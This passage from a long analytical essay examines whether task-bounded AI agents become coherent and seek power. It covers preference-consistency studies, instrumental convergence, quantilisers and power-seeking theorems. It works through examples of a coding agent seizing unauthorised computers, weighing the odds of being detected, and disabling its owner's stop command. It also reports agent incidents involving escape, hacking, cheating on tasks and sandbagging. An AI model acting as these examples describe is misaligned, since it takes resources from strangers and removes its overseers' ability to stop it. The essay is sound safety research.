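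A contract fixes this by having John give up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy and David give up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. This could be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of offer is much more common, so they randomise to balance the concessions. Suppose John's concession changes 10 per cent of their final pizzas from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would then change 20 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni. If John always concedes and David concedes with probability 1/2, the share of anchovy stays the same and 10 per cent of final pizzas change from mushroom to pepperoni. John gains 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 in expected utility and David gains 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1.

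*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that this kind of incompleteness is unstable. The committee's members would sign contracts until a single utility function described the whole committee, and an agent with gaps in its preferences would rewire or commit itself in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a rough argument and admit that it can fail if bargaining breaks down or the members expect different offers. They also admit that it is odd for agents who ignore the future while trading to sign contracts for its sake.

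Thornley answered that the veto is only one way of handling preference gaps. An agent that looks ahead can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni, so it accepts the anchovy and gets the benefit while keeping its gaps. An agent that doesn't never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

Wentworth and Lorell had already raised the possibility that a designer or a training process completes the agent's preferences in advance. Thornley pointed out that the designer would need to know something about the offers to come. A short-sighted agent might choose A over B with probability *p*. In half of the situations it meets, keeping A makes it miss an improved A, and in the other half, keeping B makes it miss an improved B. Its chance of missing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 whatever *p* is, so the designer can't help by fixing its choice. If the first kind of situation comes up 60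 per cent of the time, an agent that always picks B misses out only 40 per cent of the time, so the designer has a reason to make it prefer B.

The version with a designer is probably the most relevant to task systems, because developers train these systems in advance and usually know roughly what choices the systems will face.

### Who bears the loss in an episodic system

A money pump needs a chain of choices and someone who bears the loss. The coding agent can supply both within one episode, because it makes hundreds of choices and any money it wastes on switching servers leaves less for the repair. If developers score it on the finished program, training should discourage it from cycling through the same options. The translator can't be pumped because it makes no chain of choices.

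Suppose developers reset an agent every night, but each run inherits the server that the last one left behind. On Monday the agent pays $1 of its owner's money to switch from server P to server Q, on Tuesday it pays $1 to switch from Q to R, and on Wednesday it pays $1 to switch from R back to P. Each run gets a server it prefers to the one it found, and none has any record of the others. The agent has lost nothing by its own standards on any day, but its owner is $3 poorer and has the same server as before. Any pressure to fix the cycle has to come from the owner, who sees the bill, or from developers who want to keep the owner as a customer.

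Thornley's rule has the same problem because it requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. If the agent replaces repair A with B on Monday and a fresh run accepts A− on Tuesday, no run has broken the rule, since Tuesday's run never turned A down. A file of notes would solve this, as would an instruction never to accept a version that is slower than an earlier one and no easier to read. The owner can therefore prevent the loss by keeping records, without giving the agent complete preferences.

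Resets also don't protect the owner from inconsistent spending. Suppose the agent spends $30 of computing to remove a minor fault in one run, and in another refuses to spend $10 on a fault that is just as bad. The agent could not have detected a mistake from within either run. But a developer who compares thousands of runs will find that the same money could have removed more faults, and will have reason to train the agent to be more consistent in how much it will spend to remove a fault of a given severity.

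So developers do have an incentive to make task systems more consistent, but only where inconsistency causes faults or wastes their owners' money or time. The incentive doesn't extend to harmless inconsistencies, such as indenting with tabs in one run and spaces in the next, and it gives the agent no reason to start caring about what happens after its task ends.

### Coherence as a force

Grace argues only that certain pressures make coherence more likely, which is a weaker claim than the coherence argument makes. A system with conflicting preferences may revise them to remove the conflict. Its makers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more coherent. Or it may lose out to systems that waste less.

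Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with extra morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. It ends up paying $6 a week for a worse membership than the $5 one. A utility function can account for this, since the assistant might like agreeing to things. But if it actually wants both a better membership and to save money, and weighs these differently each time, then its motives really do conflict. Either the assistant or the people who make and use it would have reason to remove the conflict, which would change its behaviour.

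Grace also guesses how the creature would change. If it will trade a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, reform will more likely leave it with a fixed rate of about twelve than with a preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will want roughly what it wanted before but pursue it with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed. If this is right, reforming the coding agent should mostly make it more efficient at repairing programs. Nothing in the process would obviously give it a new interest in events outside the task.

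Her footnotes also cover the system's owner. A system that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays than on other days may be consistent, if it values them more then. But if its owner wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and the system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money, and the owner has reason to change the system.

Grace doesn't know how strong these forces are. People still make the inconsistent choices between gambles that Yudkowsky described, even after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she adds that computers have sometimes quickly done things that took evolution that long.

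In the discussion under Grace's post, Shah agreed that the argument applies to agents that already care about something fairly simple. He repeated that rationality alone doesn't give a system goals, and he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

Grace suggested distinguishing systems that weakly have goals, meaning they have some drive towards something at least some of the time, from systems that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah largely agreed that systems of the weak kind could be pushed towards the strong kind, though neither claimed to know how far. Shah's doubt about whether a system has goals at all matters much more for the translator than for the coding agent, which has at least weak goals while it works.

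Richard Ngo objected that Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but when she tries to define them she falls back on what the agent tends to bring about across a range of circumstances. He thought nobody really knew what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent utility maximiser. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. You could prove theorems about health points, and they bear some relation to actual health, but they would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted that use but maintained that utilities are a poor guide to how a mind works.

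Both points seem right about the coding agent. A utility function could be a good way to track whether its spending is sensible, but that doesn't mean it would help us understand how the agent chooses its next step.

### Measured consistency in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could only answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

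They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for instance, the language model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

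A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. A system that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes. The rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them within logs of software work, although they ran these checks mainly on GPT-4o and its smaller version.

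This is decent evidence that more capable models give more consistent answers. It is weaker evidence about completeness, because a model that may only answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models lacked a firm preference, some kept picking the same letter when the options were swapped. They interpreted this as indifference, partly because their utility model fitted better when they treated such answers as 50–50. A model with a preferential gap might well do the same thing. To tell the two apart, one would have to improve one option slightly and ask again.

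The format matters a great deal for their most widely discussed result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The neutral answer could be a habit from training, so this doesn't prove that there is no underlying ranking, but any such ranking may never affect what GPT-4o does when it can decline to choose.

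Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, repeated the test of scale on 20 newer models from 10 providers, and made the models start on the tasks they chose. The models chose between questions to answer, between pieces of professional work, and between shorter and longer versions of the same chore. Again, cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose, so the trend isn't limited to hypothetical outcomes like getting a kayak. Several models had a strong bias towards the first or second option, which the researchers corrected for statistically.

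Models, especially the more capable ones, avoided tedious work such as putting lists in alphabetical order, and they ranked real estate tasks near the bottom. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so developers' aims are a poor explanation for such preferences. This is some evidence that pressure from developers does not by itself determine what a task system prefers.

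A lack of cycles also concerns only the order of the options, while a utility function has to get the spacing between them right too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this spacing in models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would need to be paid $20 to swap the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But an assistant that shops for its user would rely on judgements like these, and could waste the user's money as Grace's gym assistant does.

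*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) urges caution about tests of this kind, because language models can look rational in one narrow domain and fragile in another, and the results depend on the prompt, the model and the version. It recommends using the tests to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

### From choices to work

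Even if the coding agent ranks outcomes consistently when its owner asks, the ranking may not affect the repair. Mazeika and colleagues began to test whether such rankings affect behaviour by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But these questions still asked about preferences, so the result does not show whether the rankings affect how a model carries out a task such as the repair.

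Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the work they produce. They first repeated the earlier procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition. They told the models that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving many lives in a country it favoured. In the other, the model had ranked it low.

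The models did not try harder for the outcomes they preferred, as they should have if their rankings worked like goals. Judges who couldn't see the prompts picked the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Larger gaps in utility did not raise that figure, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

When Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important it was to perform well, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. Telling the models that they were "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", also helped. So the null result isn't because the models were already doing their best, or because the judges couldn't recognise better work.

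But the models did respond to consequences. When winning would have funded something harmful, judges preferred their work to work written with no outcome at stake only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Some things a model disfavours do seem to affect its work, but the ranking from forced choices doesn't seem to be a good way to find out which. Zhou and Ackerman tested short writing tasks and left out the most capable models because of the cost, so an agent that works for hours might behave differently.

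Games show a similar mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict what they would do in the final round of games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves ended up with. A failure to plan ahead can't explain this, since no later rounds remained.

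Choices within a task look more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results and inferred from their choices how they weighed outcomes such as false alarms against missed cases. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. An equivalent test for the coding agent would give it many programs with different deadlines and record when it risks a rewrite and when it settles for a workaround.

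## Whether bounded goals give reasons to seek resources and resist shutdown

Suppose the coding agent's only final goal is a working program at the end of its eight hours. Many writers on AI risk would still expect it to seek computers, money and its own survival, because these would help it repair the program. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue the same instrumental subgoals, whatever their final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An online reference article, *Instrumental convergence*, gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Even if we didn't know what it was for, we could tell that technologically advanced aliens had made it, since many different purposes would call for one.

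In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow asks whether seeking resources and resisting shutdown are means to a wide range of ends. He separates the claim that power would be useful to agents with most goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. The second claim needs more support, because something useful may not be worth the time or effort it takes. For example, an extra hour of testing would help with nearly any repair, but a coding agent may have better uses for the hour.

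Drexler accepts that many goals give an AI system reasons to seek resources and resist shutdown, but he thinks only goals of indefinite scope and duration do so. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and applying more intelligence to that sentence would not broaden the goal. He argues that practically all the tasks people want done are or could be bounded in this way, including developing and upgrading other AI systems. A system with a bounded task would waste effort by building up resources for the long term. Developers who optimise a system for its task will also remove abilities it doesn't need, which Drexler says will leave it no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

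Drexler also records a remark that challenges this argument. In a conversation around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a system with a very narrow goal, playing the best possible game of chess, could pursue an enormous subgoal, turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. All of that effort would be on-task, because all the machinery would play chess.

### Four kinds of bound

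People call a goal "bounded" for at least four different reasons:

- It has a deadline, so only what happens up to a certain time counts. The coding agent gets no credit for a repair it finishes in the ninth hour.
- It has a limited scope, so only some features of the world count. The agent cares whether this program works and is indifferent to everything else on its owner's machines.
- It puts a cost on effort and side effects. The agent loses utility when it uses computing time or changes things that nobody asked it to change.
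- It has a ceiling on utility. A full repair is worth 1, and nothing is worth more.

Drexler usually has several of these in mind at once. He expects stronger optimisation to reduce risk when objectives are bounded in space, time and scope and also penalise resource use and off-task effects. But a goal can have any one of the four properties without the others.

The goal of Minsky's chess player is limited in scope to one game. This limit doesn't protect other people's resources, because the player could still use them as a means to win. It may make matters worse, because the player has no reason to leave the rest of the world intact. The goal also has a maximum value if a win is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. But as long as a win isn't certain, more machinery could make it more likely.

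A deadline helps more, because a player with two hours on its clock can't turn a continent into chess hardware. It could still take over existing computers if that needs only a few minutes, so a deadline protects less as systems get faster and can do more in the time allowed. A penalty for using resources, by contrast, gives the player a reason not to take machinery even when it could do so easily.

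Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a different example, an agent whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has counted correctly, so even after reaching its quota it has a reason to keep checking, and perhaps to build more sensors and computers to help it check.

Making a billion paperclips satisfies this goal no better than making a million, but the agent still has a reason to keep checking its work. It maximises the probability that it has met the quota, and that probability can always go a little higher. Limiting the goal's scope doesn't prevent this either, for the same reason as in the chess example.

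If the paperclips have to exist by Friday, then on Saturday no amount of recounting can make a difference. (An agent that gives a one-in-a-million chance to its clock being wrong would still have a tiny reason to continue, if continuing is free.)

A small utility penalty for each recount is enough to make the agent stop recounting, even without a deadline. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.001 chance that it has fallen short, and each recount halves this chance by finding and fixing any shortfall. The first recount raises expected utility by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and so on. If each recount also lowers utility by 0.00001, the agent does the sixth, which gains about 0.000016, but not the seventh, which would gain only about 0.000008. Without the penalty, it would keep recounting indefinitely, because each recount would still raise expected utility slightly.

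A ceiling on utility does make wild gambles unattractive. Suppose an agent can either make a million paperclips by ordinary means, with a 95 per cent chance of success, or try a scheme with a 1 per cent chance of producing a billion and a 99 per cent chance of producing none. An agent that values every paperclip equally expects 950,000 from the ordinary method and 10 million from the scheme, so it tries the scheme. An agent whose utility reaches its maximum of 1 at a quota of a million chooses the ordinary method, because its expected utility is 0.95, compared with 0.01 for the scheme.

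Of the four, the penalty on effort and side effects seems the most useful for discouraging an agent from seizing resources, but it is also the one that designers have to get right. Drexler notes that the price designers put on computing need not match its market price and could be set to shape the system. Setting a penalty for side effects is harder. A charge for computing time doesn't deter an agent from deleting somebody's files, and the designer may not have thought to penalise that. Drexler hopes that models trained to predict what people would approve of could fill such gaps, but this depends heavily on how accurate those models are in unusual cases.

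### Extra computers for one repair

Suppose the coding agent expects to succeed with probability 0.95 on the computers its owner gave it, and with probability 0.97 if it takes over some extra ones. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If taking the extra computers costs the agent *c* in utility, then

EU(stay) = 0.95 and EU(take) = 0.97 − *c*.

A maximiser takes the computers whenever *c* is below 0.02. If *c* is zero, it takes them even for an improvement from 0.95 to 0.950001.

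This is often harmless. If a successful repair is worth $1,000 to the agent's owner, and the agent weighs money as the owner does, it will pay $15 to rent the extra computers but not $25, as a good human contractor would. This becomes a problem when the agent can use a stranger's computers without paying, because its utility function doesn't count the stranger's loss.

The risk of discovery can deter the agent from taking the computers even if nobody designs a penalty for it. Suppose that someone notices the takeover with probability *p* and ends the run, so that the repair fails. Taking the computers then has an expected utility of 0.97 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.95 only if *p* is below about 0.02. A 3 per cent chance of discovery would therefore be enough to deter the agent.

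That deterrent works because the agent has a lot to lose, so a maximiser with a bounded goal is probably most dangerous when it is about to fail. Suppose ten minutes remain, the tests are failing, and the agent puts its chance of success without the extra computers at 0.05. It would take them even if the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, because its chance of success would then be 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.097, which is still higher than 0.05.

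Critics of Drexler have used such cases against his model. In an online discussion, one asked what a service would do if it realised it could seize many more resources to fulfil its bounded utility function. Leaving them alone would be irrational by the standard of that function, but a service that took them would seem rather unsafe and would hardly fit the description of a system that uses bounded resources.

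A defender of the model answered that the service would take the resources. The defender used "bounded goal" to mean a goal with a time limit, not one with a ceiling on utility, and hoped that the service would have no way to seize a lot of resources and use them within that limit.

Given the numbers above, the critic's dilemma seems too simple. If the utility function includes a penalty of more than 0.02 for taking computers without permission, a perfectly rational service will not take them. So to predict whether a rational service will take computers, we need to know what its utility function penalises.

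The defender's hope also seems too weak to rely on for agents that work for hours on a networked machine. It is reasonable for the translator, which finishes in seconds and has no way to rent or steal anything, but a coding agent can start a hundred rented servers with a few commands. Drexler's point about waste doesn't help here, because the extra computers improve the repair. His argument gives good reasons to expect that a service won't build up resources for use after its task, but much weaker reasons to expect restraint during the task, unless somebody has made using resources count against the agent.

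### Shutdown before and after delivery

How a bounded goal affects shutdown also depends on when the shutdown would occur. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the owner will stop the run early, perhaps to use the machine for something more urgent. The agent's chance of success then falls from 0.95 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If disabling the stop command had no other effect on that chance, it would raise it by 0.095, nearly five times the gain from the extra computers.

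Once the agent has delivered the program, shutting it down can't affect the result. An agent that cares only about that program has no reason to resist, though it has no reason to welcome shutdown either.

A designer might try to remove the incentive to resist by giving some value *s* to a run that the owner stops. Leaving the command alone then has an expected utility of 0.855 + 0.1*s*, while disabling it still has 0.95. These are equal when *s* = 0.95. A lower value gives the agent a reason to disable the command, while a value of 1 makes it prefer being stopped to carrying on, so it might try to alarm its owner. The right value also changes during the run as the repair goes well or badly, so a fixed value would be wrong most of the time.

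Whether a service needs to protect itself also depends on its task. Drexler observes that service systems typically avoid their own destruction, as self-driving cars do, but that missiles are an exception.

### Satisficers and quantilisers

All these calculations assume that the agent takes the best option, but an agent might accept one that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficing coding agent might accept any plan with at least a 0.9 chance of success.

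A satisficer differs from a maximiser whose utility has a ceiling. Bostrom's paperclip agent has such a ceiling but is still a maximiser, because it always prefers a higher probability of meeting its quota. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 would stop once it was 99 per cent sure it had met the quota.

The satisficing coding agent has no need for the extra computers, because its ordinary plan already reaches 0.95. But the plan that uses them reaches 0.97, so it is acceptable too. Which one the agent picks depends on something the threshold doesn't settle, such as the order in which it thinks of plans. If its owner raises the threshold to 0.96, only the plan with the extra computers passes. So a satisficer lacks the maximiser's reason to seize resources, but has no reason of its own not to. (Some people also worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, which is a question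 about self-modification.)

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantiliser, which specifies more fully how the agent chooses among the good options. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each plan. That probability might be how often human contractors would follow the plan. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks a plan from that fraction at random, preserving the plans' relative probabilities.

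If a plan had probability B(*a*) in the base distribution, its new probability Q(*a*) is B(*a*)/*q* if it falls entirely within the top fraction, and less otherwise. Hence

Q(*a*) ≤ B(*a*)/*q*.

With *q* = 0.1, a quantiliser can make no plan more than ten times as likely as it was among the contractors' plans, so average harm can rise at most tenfold too. If the contractors' plans do $2 of damage on average, the quantiliser's do at most $20 on average. This limit covers every kind of damage, including kinds nobody thought to forbid.

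Suppose that one contractor in 10,000 would take over a stranger's computers:

| Plan | Share among contractors | Chance of success | Share for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair | 60% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Careful repair | 39.99% | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| Repair with seized computers | 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.1% |

The contractors succeed about 86 per cent of the time on average and the quantiliser 95 per cent, so the quantiliser gets most of the available improvement. It seizes computers in one run out of a thousand, whereas a maximiser that lost nothing by seizing them would do so in every run.

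A one-in-a-thousand chance of a seizure per run may still be too high for a service that many people use. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one seizure is about 63 per cent, compared with roughly 10 per cent for the contractors. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilises each step separately. With *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence of three steps could become 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as it is for the contractors. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to choose among whole plans, which is much harder for a run of several hundred steps.

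The base distribution matters just as much. Human contractors rarely seize computers, but nobody has a complete list of what they would do, and if a language model proposes the plans instead, they may be harmful more often. Developers already do something similar when they draw ten answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely, so bad answers stay fairly rare if they were rare enough at the start.

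### Theorems about power

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals would lead an agent to seek power, which here means roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves indefinitely among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less. A state's power is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions.

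Suppose an agent can stop in one of several places, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and it puts full weight on where it ends up. With one place available, it can expect a value of 1/2. The better of two places averages 2/3, and the best of three averages 3/4. More options therefore give the agent more power, though each new option adds less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose one action leads to all the options that another does, or to equivalent ones, plus others. If we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves an agent in a single state permanently, so most reward functions favour avoiding it if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

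Seeking power is still not always optimal. Turner and colleagues note that it can be a detour. In an appendix, they describe a small environment where one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the move to the lower-power state is more often optimal.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of this work to agents that always come within some margin of the best possible score. If one state offers an optimal agent 3/4 and another offers it 2/3, an agent that loses at most 0.05 in any state still has more power in the first, because the gap between them is about 0.08. This matters for satisficers, since an agent that only does well enough would also be better placed with more power. But the result concerns how much an agent could achieve from each state, and it doesn't show that a satisficer would choose the state where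 it has more power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney seeks a result that doesn't depend on endless trajectories or step-by-step rewards. He considers an expected utility maximiser that makes a finite series of choices and then reaches one of finitely many outcomes. He represents ignorance about its goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that doesn't rule out any region of possible functions. The distribution is also symmetric, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. He excludes agents that value all outcomes equally.

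In Tarsney's simplest sense, an agent gains power when it can still bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, plus some new ones. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose such a gain. If the new possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, the agent chooses the gain with probability 1, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which is all it could do if dead, but can also act. Free information counts too, because the agent could ignore it.

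His framework has finitely many outcomes, so every utility function in it has an upper bound. His results therefore confirm that an upper bound alone doesn't remove the incentive to seek power.

Tarsney also proves a limit on this kind of argument, which is that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the rest. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth can get an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome can get 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So we can't rank the two situations by power in a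 way that predicts an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

Most real choices also close off some options while opening others, so Tarsney's clearest cases will be rare. He thinks the results would be more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. If AI agents have many rivals and seeking power is risky, the results may predict very little about what they do.

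Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion using a similar method. He found that randomly chosen desires make a rational agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires, and to keep more choices open for later. But he found no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. A reader of his draft objected that his models contain no actions comparable to surviving or acquiring resources, so they could hardly have shown a tendency towards either. Gallow has also warned that some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, make the thesis true but uninteresting, because power in that sense is obviously useful.

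Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much several of the theorems reveal about existential risk from AI. By Tarsney's summary, Thorstad concludes that they don't show what they are claimed to show. Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about goals and environments.

### What a short task changes

Turner and colleagues model an agent that acts for ever. If it discounts each step by 10 per cent, a reward fifty steps away has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so options that far ahead hardly affect its choice. Rewards after a deadline would have no weight, so the argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown would apply only to the time before the deadline.

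Tarsney's agents do have an end point, but his assumption of symmetry doesn't fit a bounded task. Suppose a coding agent's task has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the program works and whether the agent has seized a stranger's computers. Its utility function gives 1 to the two outcomes in which the program works and 0 to the other two. Swapping the utilities of "works, nothing seized" and "broken, computers seized" produces a function that gives 1 whenever the agent has seized the computers, whether or not the program works.

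Symmetry implies that this second goal is just as likely as the first. That assumption may be fair when we know nothing about an agent, but it is a strange one to make about a coding agent that developers built to repair programs. As one participant in a related discussion observed, listing things we would like AI to do produces different examples from imagining agents with goals, and behaviour that is common in one set can be rare in the other.

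If we count only the finished programs as outcomes, Tarsney's results become relevant again. More free computing power during the run could let the agent produce a wider range of programs more reliably, which would be useful for nearly any preference about programs, including a preference for leaving them broken. So his theorems give some support to the worry that the agent would seize computers during the task, but because its goal is bounded, they don't support the worry that it would seek power afterwards.

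Even then, a bounded goal limits how much power is worth. If the coding agent already expects to succeed with probability 0.95, absolute power could raise that by at most 0.05, so the agent would not accept more than a 5 per cent chance of ruining the repair to get it. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or for whom seeking power would require large sacrifices. He also leaves aside agents averse to seeking power as such. In some cases his theorems make it certain that an agent will choose the option that gives it more power, but that would not hold for an agent with this aversion.

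Turner later stressed that the argument also rests on an assumption about how the system makes decisions. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he objects to the idea that convergence comes from reality itself, or from the space of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals and rules of thumb. He distinguishes the claim that most goals give an AI reasons for similar actions from the claim that most plans that would achieve something difficult are dangerous.

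Perhaps most of the plans that would let the coding agent repair a very difficult program in eight hours involve taking over extra computers. An agent that picked one of those plans at random would probably take over computers, but one that first tried what a careful programmer would do, and looked further only if that failed, might never consider it. This example doesn't show whether training produces agents of the careful kind.

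### The thesis as a forecast

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further than these criticisms and argues for replacing the thesis. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, which have rarely come true. Arepo considers the thesis so poorly defined that it may not have made any meaningful predictions, and suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most favourable reading, Arepo argues, it does much worse than a good high-level model of AI behaviour should. Arepo adds that relying on it might cause harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic sentiment.

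Calling instrumental convergence incoherent seems too strong, because Tarsney gives three exact definitions of a convergent instrumental goal, which differ in how likely a random agent is to pursue it, and proves theorems about each. The complaint that the thesis doesn't predict what a particular agent will do is better founded, and Tarsney's result about the limits of ranking by power supports it. The owner of a coding agent can't use a thesis about random goals to predict whether the agent will take 15 dollars' worth of extra computing, because that depends on how large a penalty the agent assigns to taking it.

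Defenders of the thesis have answered similar complaints from others by pointing out that it describes familiar patterns in economics, markets, biology and computer security. They think its failure to predict the behaviour of existing AI systems mainly shows that these systems aren't very powerful yet. They may be right about future systems, but their answer makes the thesis hard to test on current ones.

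Some recent behaviour looks like what the thesis predicts. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. It describes large groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquired resources and internet access in the process. Arepo's essay criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the best-known of these incidents, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

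These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a system with an assigned task will keep to the resources it was given. They are weaker evidence for the broad thesis, because agents that wanted only to score well on their tasks would also grab whatever helped, unless the drawbacks were large enough. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that some of the agents investigated their mortality and some took self-sacrificial action. One might expect agents that want to survive to investigate their mortality, but self-sacrifice suggests that survival wasn't their final goal.

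What such agents do with the resources after their tasks end would be more informative. An agent whose only goal is to repair a program has no further use for a stranger's computers once it has delivered the repair. If it keeps them, or hides them where a later run could find them, that would be evidence of a goal that extends beyond the episode.

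## Whether episodic training keeps goals inside the episode

The case of the seized computers assumed that the coding agent's goal was to have one working program at the end of eight hours. But such an agent's goal, whatever it turns out to be, comes from training rather than being written in. Developers train the agent on thousands of separate episodes and score each one. The hope is that an agent that is never rewarded for events after the episode won't develop goals about them.

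### Reward as a training signal

Drexler objects to treating a system trained by reinforcement learning as an agent that seeks reward as its utility. He thinks this confuses the agent with the system that trains it. The training system runs agents in various environments, records the results and uses an algorithm to produce better versions. Reward guides that algorithm, but the finished agent need not value it.

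A very small case shows where the reward goes. Suppose the coding agent either repairs a program or works around the fault, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of a repair at 1/(1 + e^−θ). A standard algorithm called REINFORCE changes θ after each episode by

Δθ = α × R × ∂ log π(*a*)/∂θ,

where R is the reward, α is the step size and π(*a*) is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. At θ = 0 the agent repairs half the time. If it makes a repair and earns a reward of 1, and α is 1, then θ rises by 0.5 and the probability of a repair goes up to 0.62. The reward has done its work as a multiplier in an update. The agent never had to observe it, and once developers freeze the parameters the agent goes on making repairs with no reward at all.

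Drexler adds evidence from practice. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games at once, researchers could not add up the scores from different games as if they measured one utility. They had to keep adjusting the scores so that the agents learned effectively. Developers also give extra reward for intermediate steps that have no value in themselves. And modern training pools the experience of many copies of an agent, including actions that lowered one copy's score but helped the others learn.

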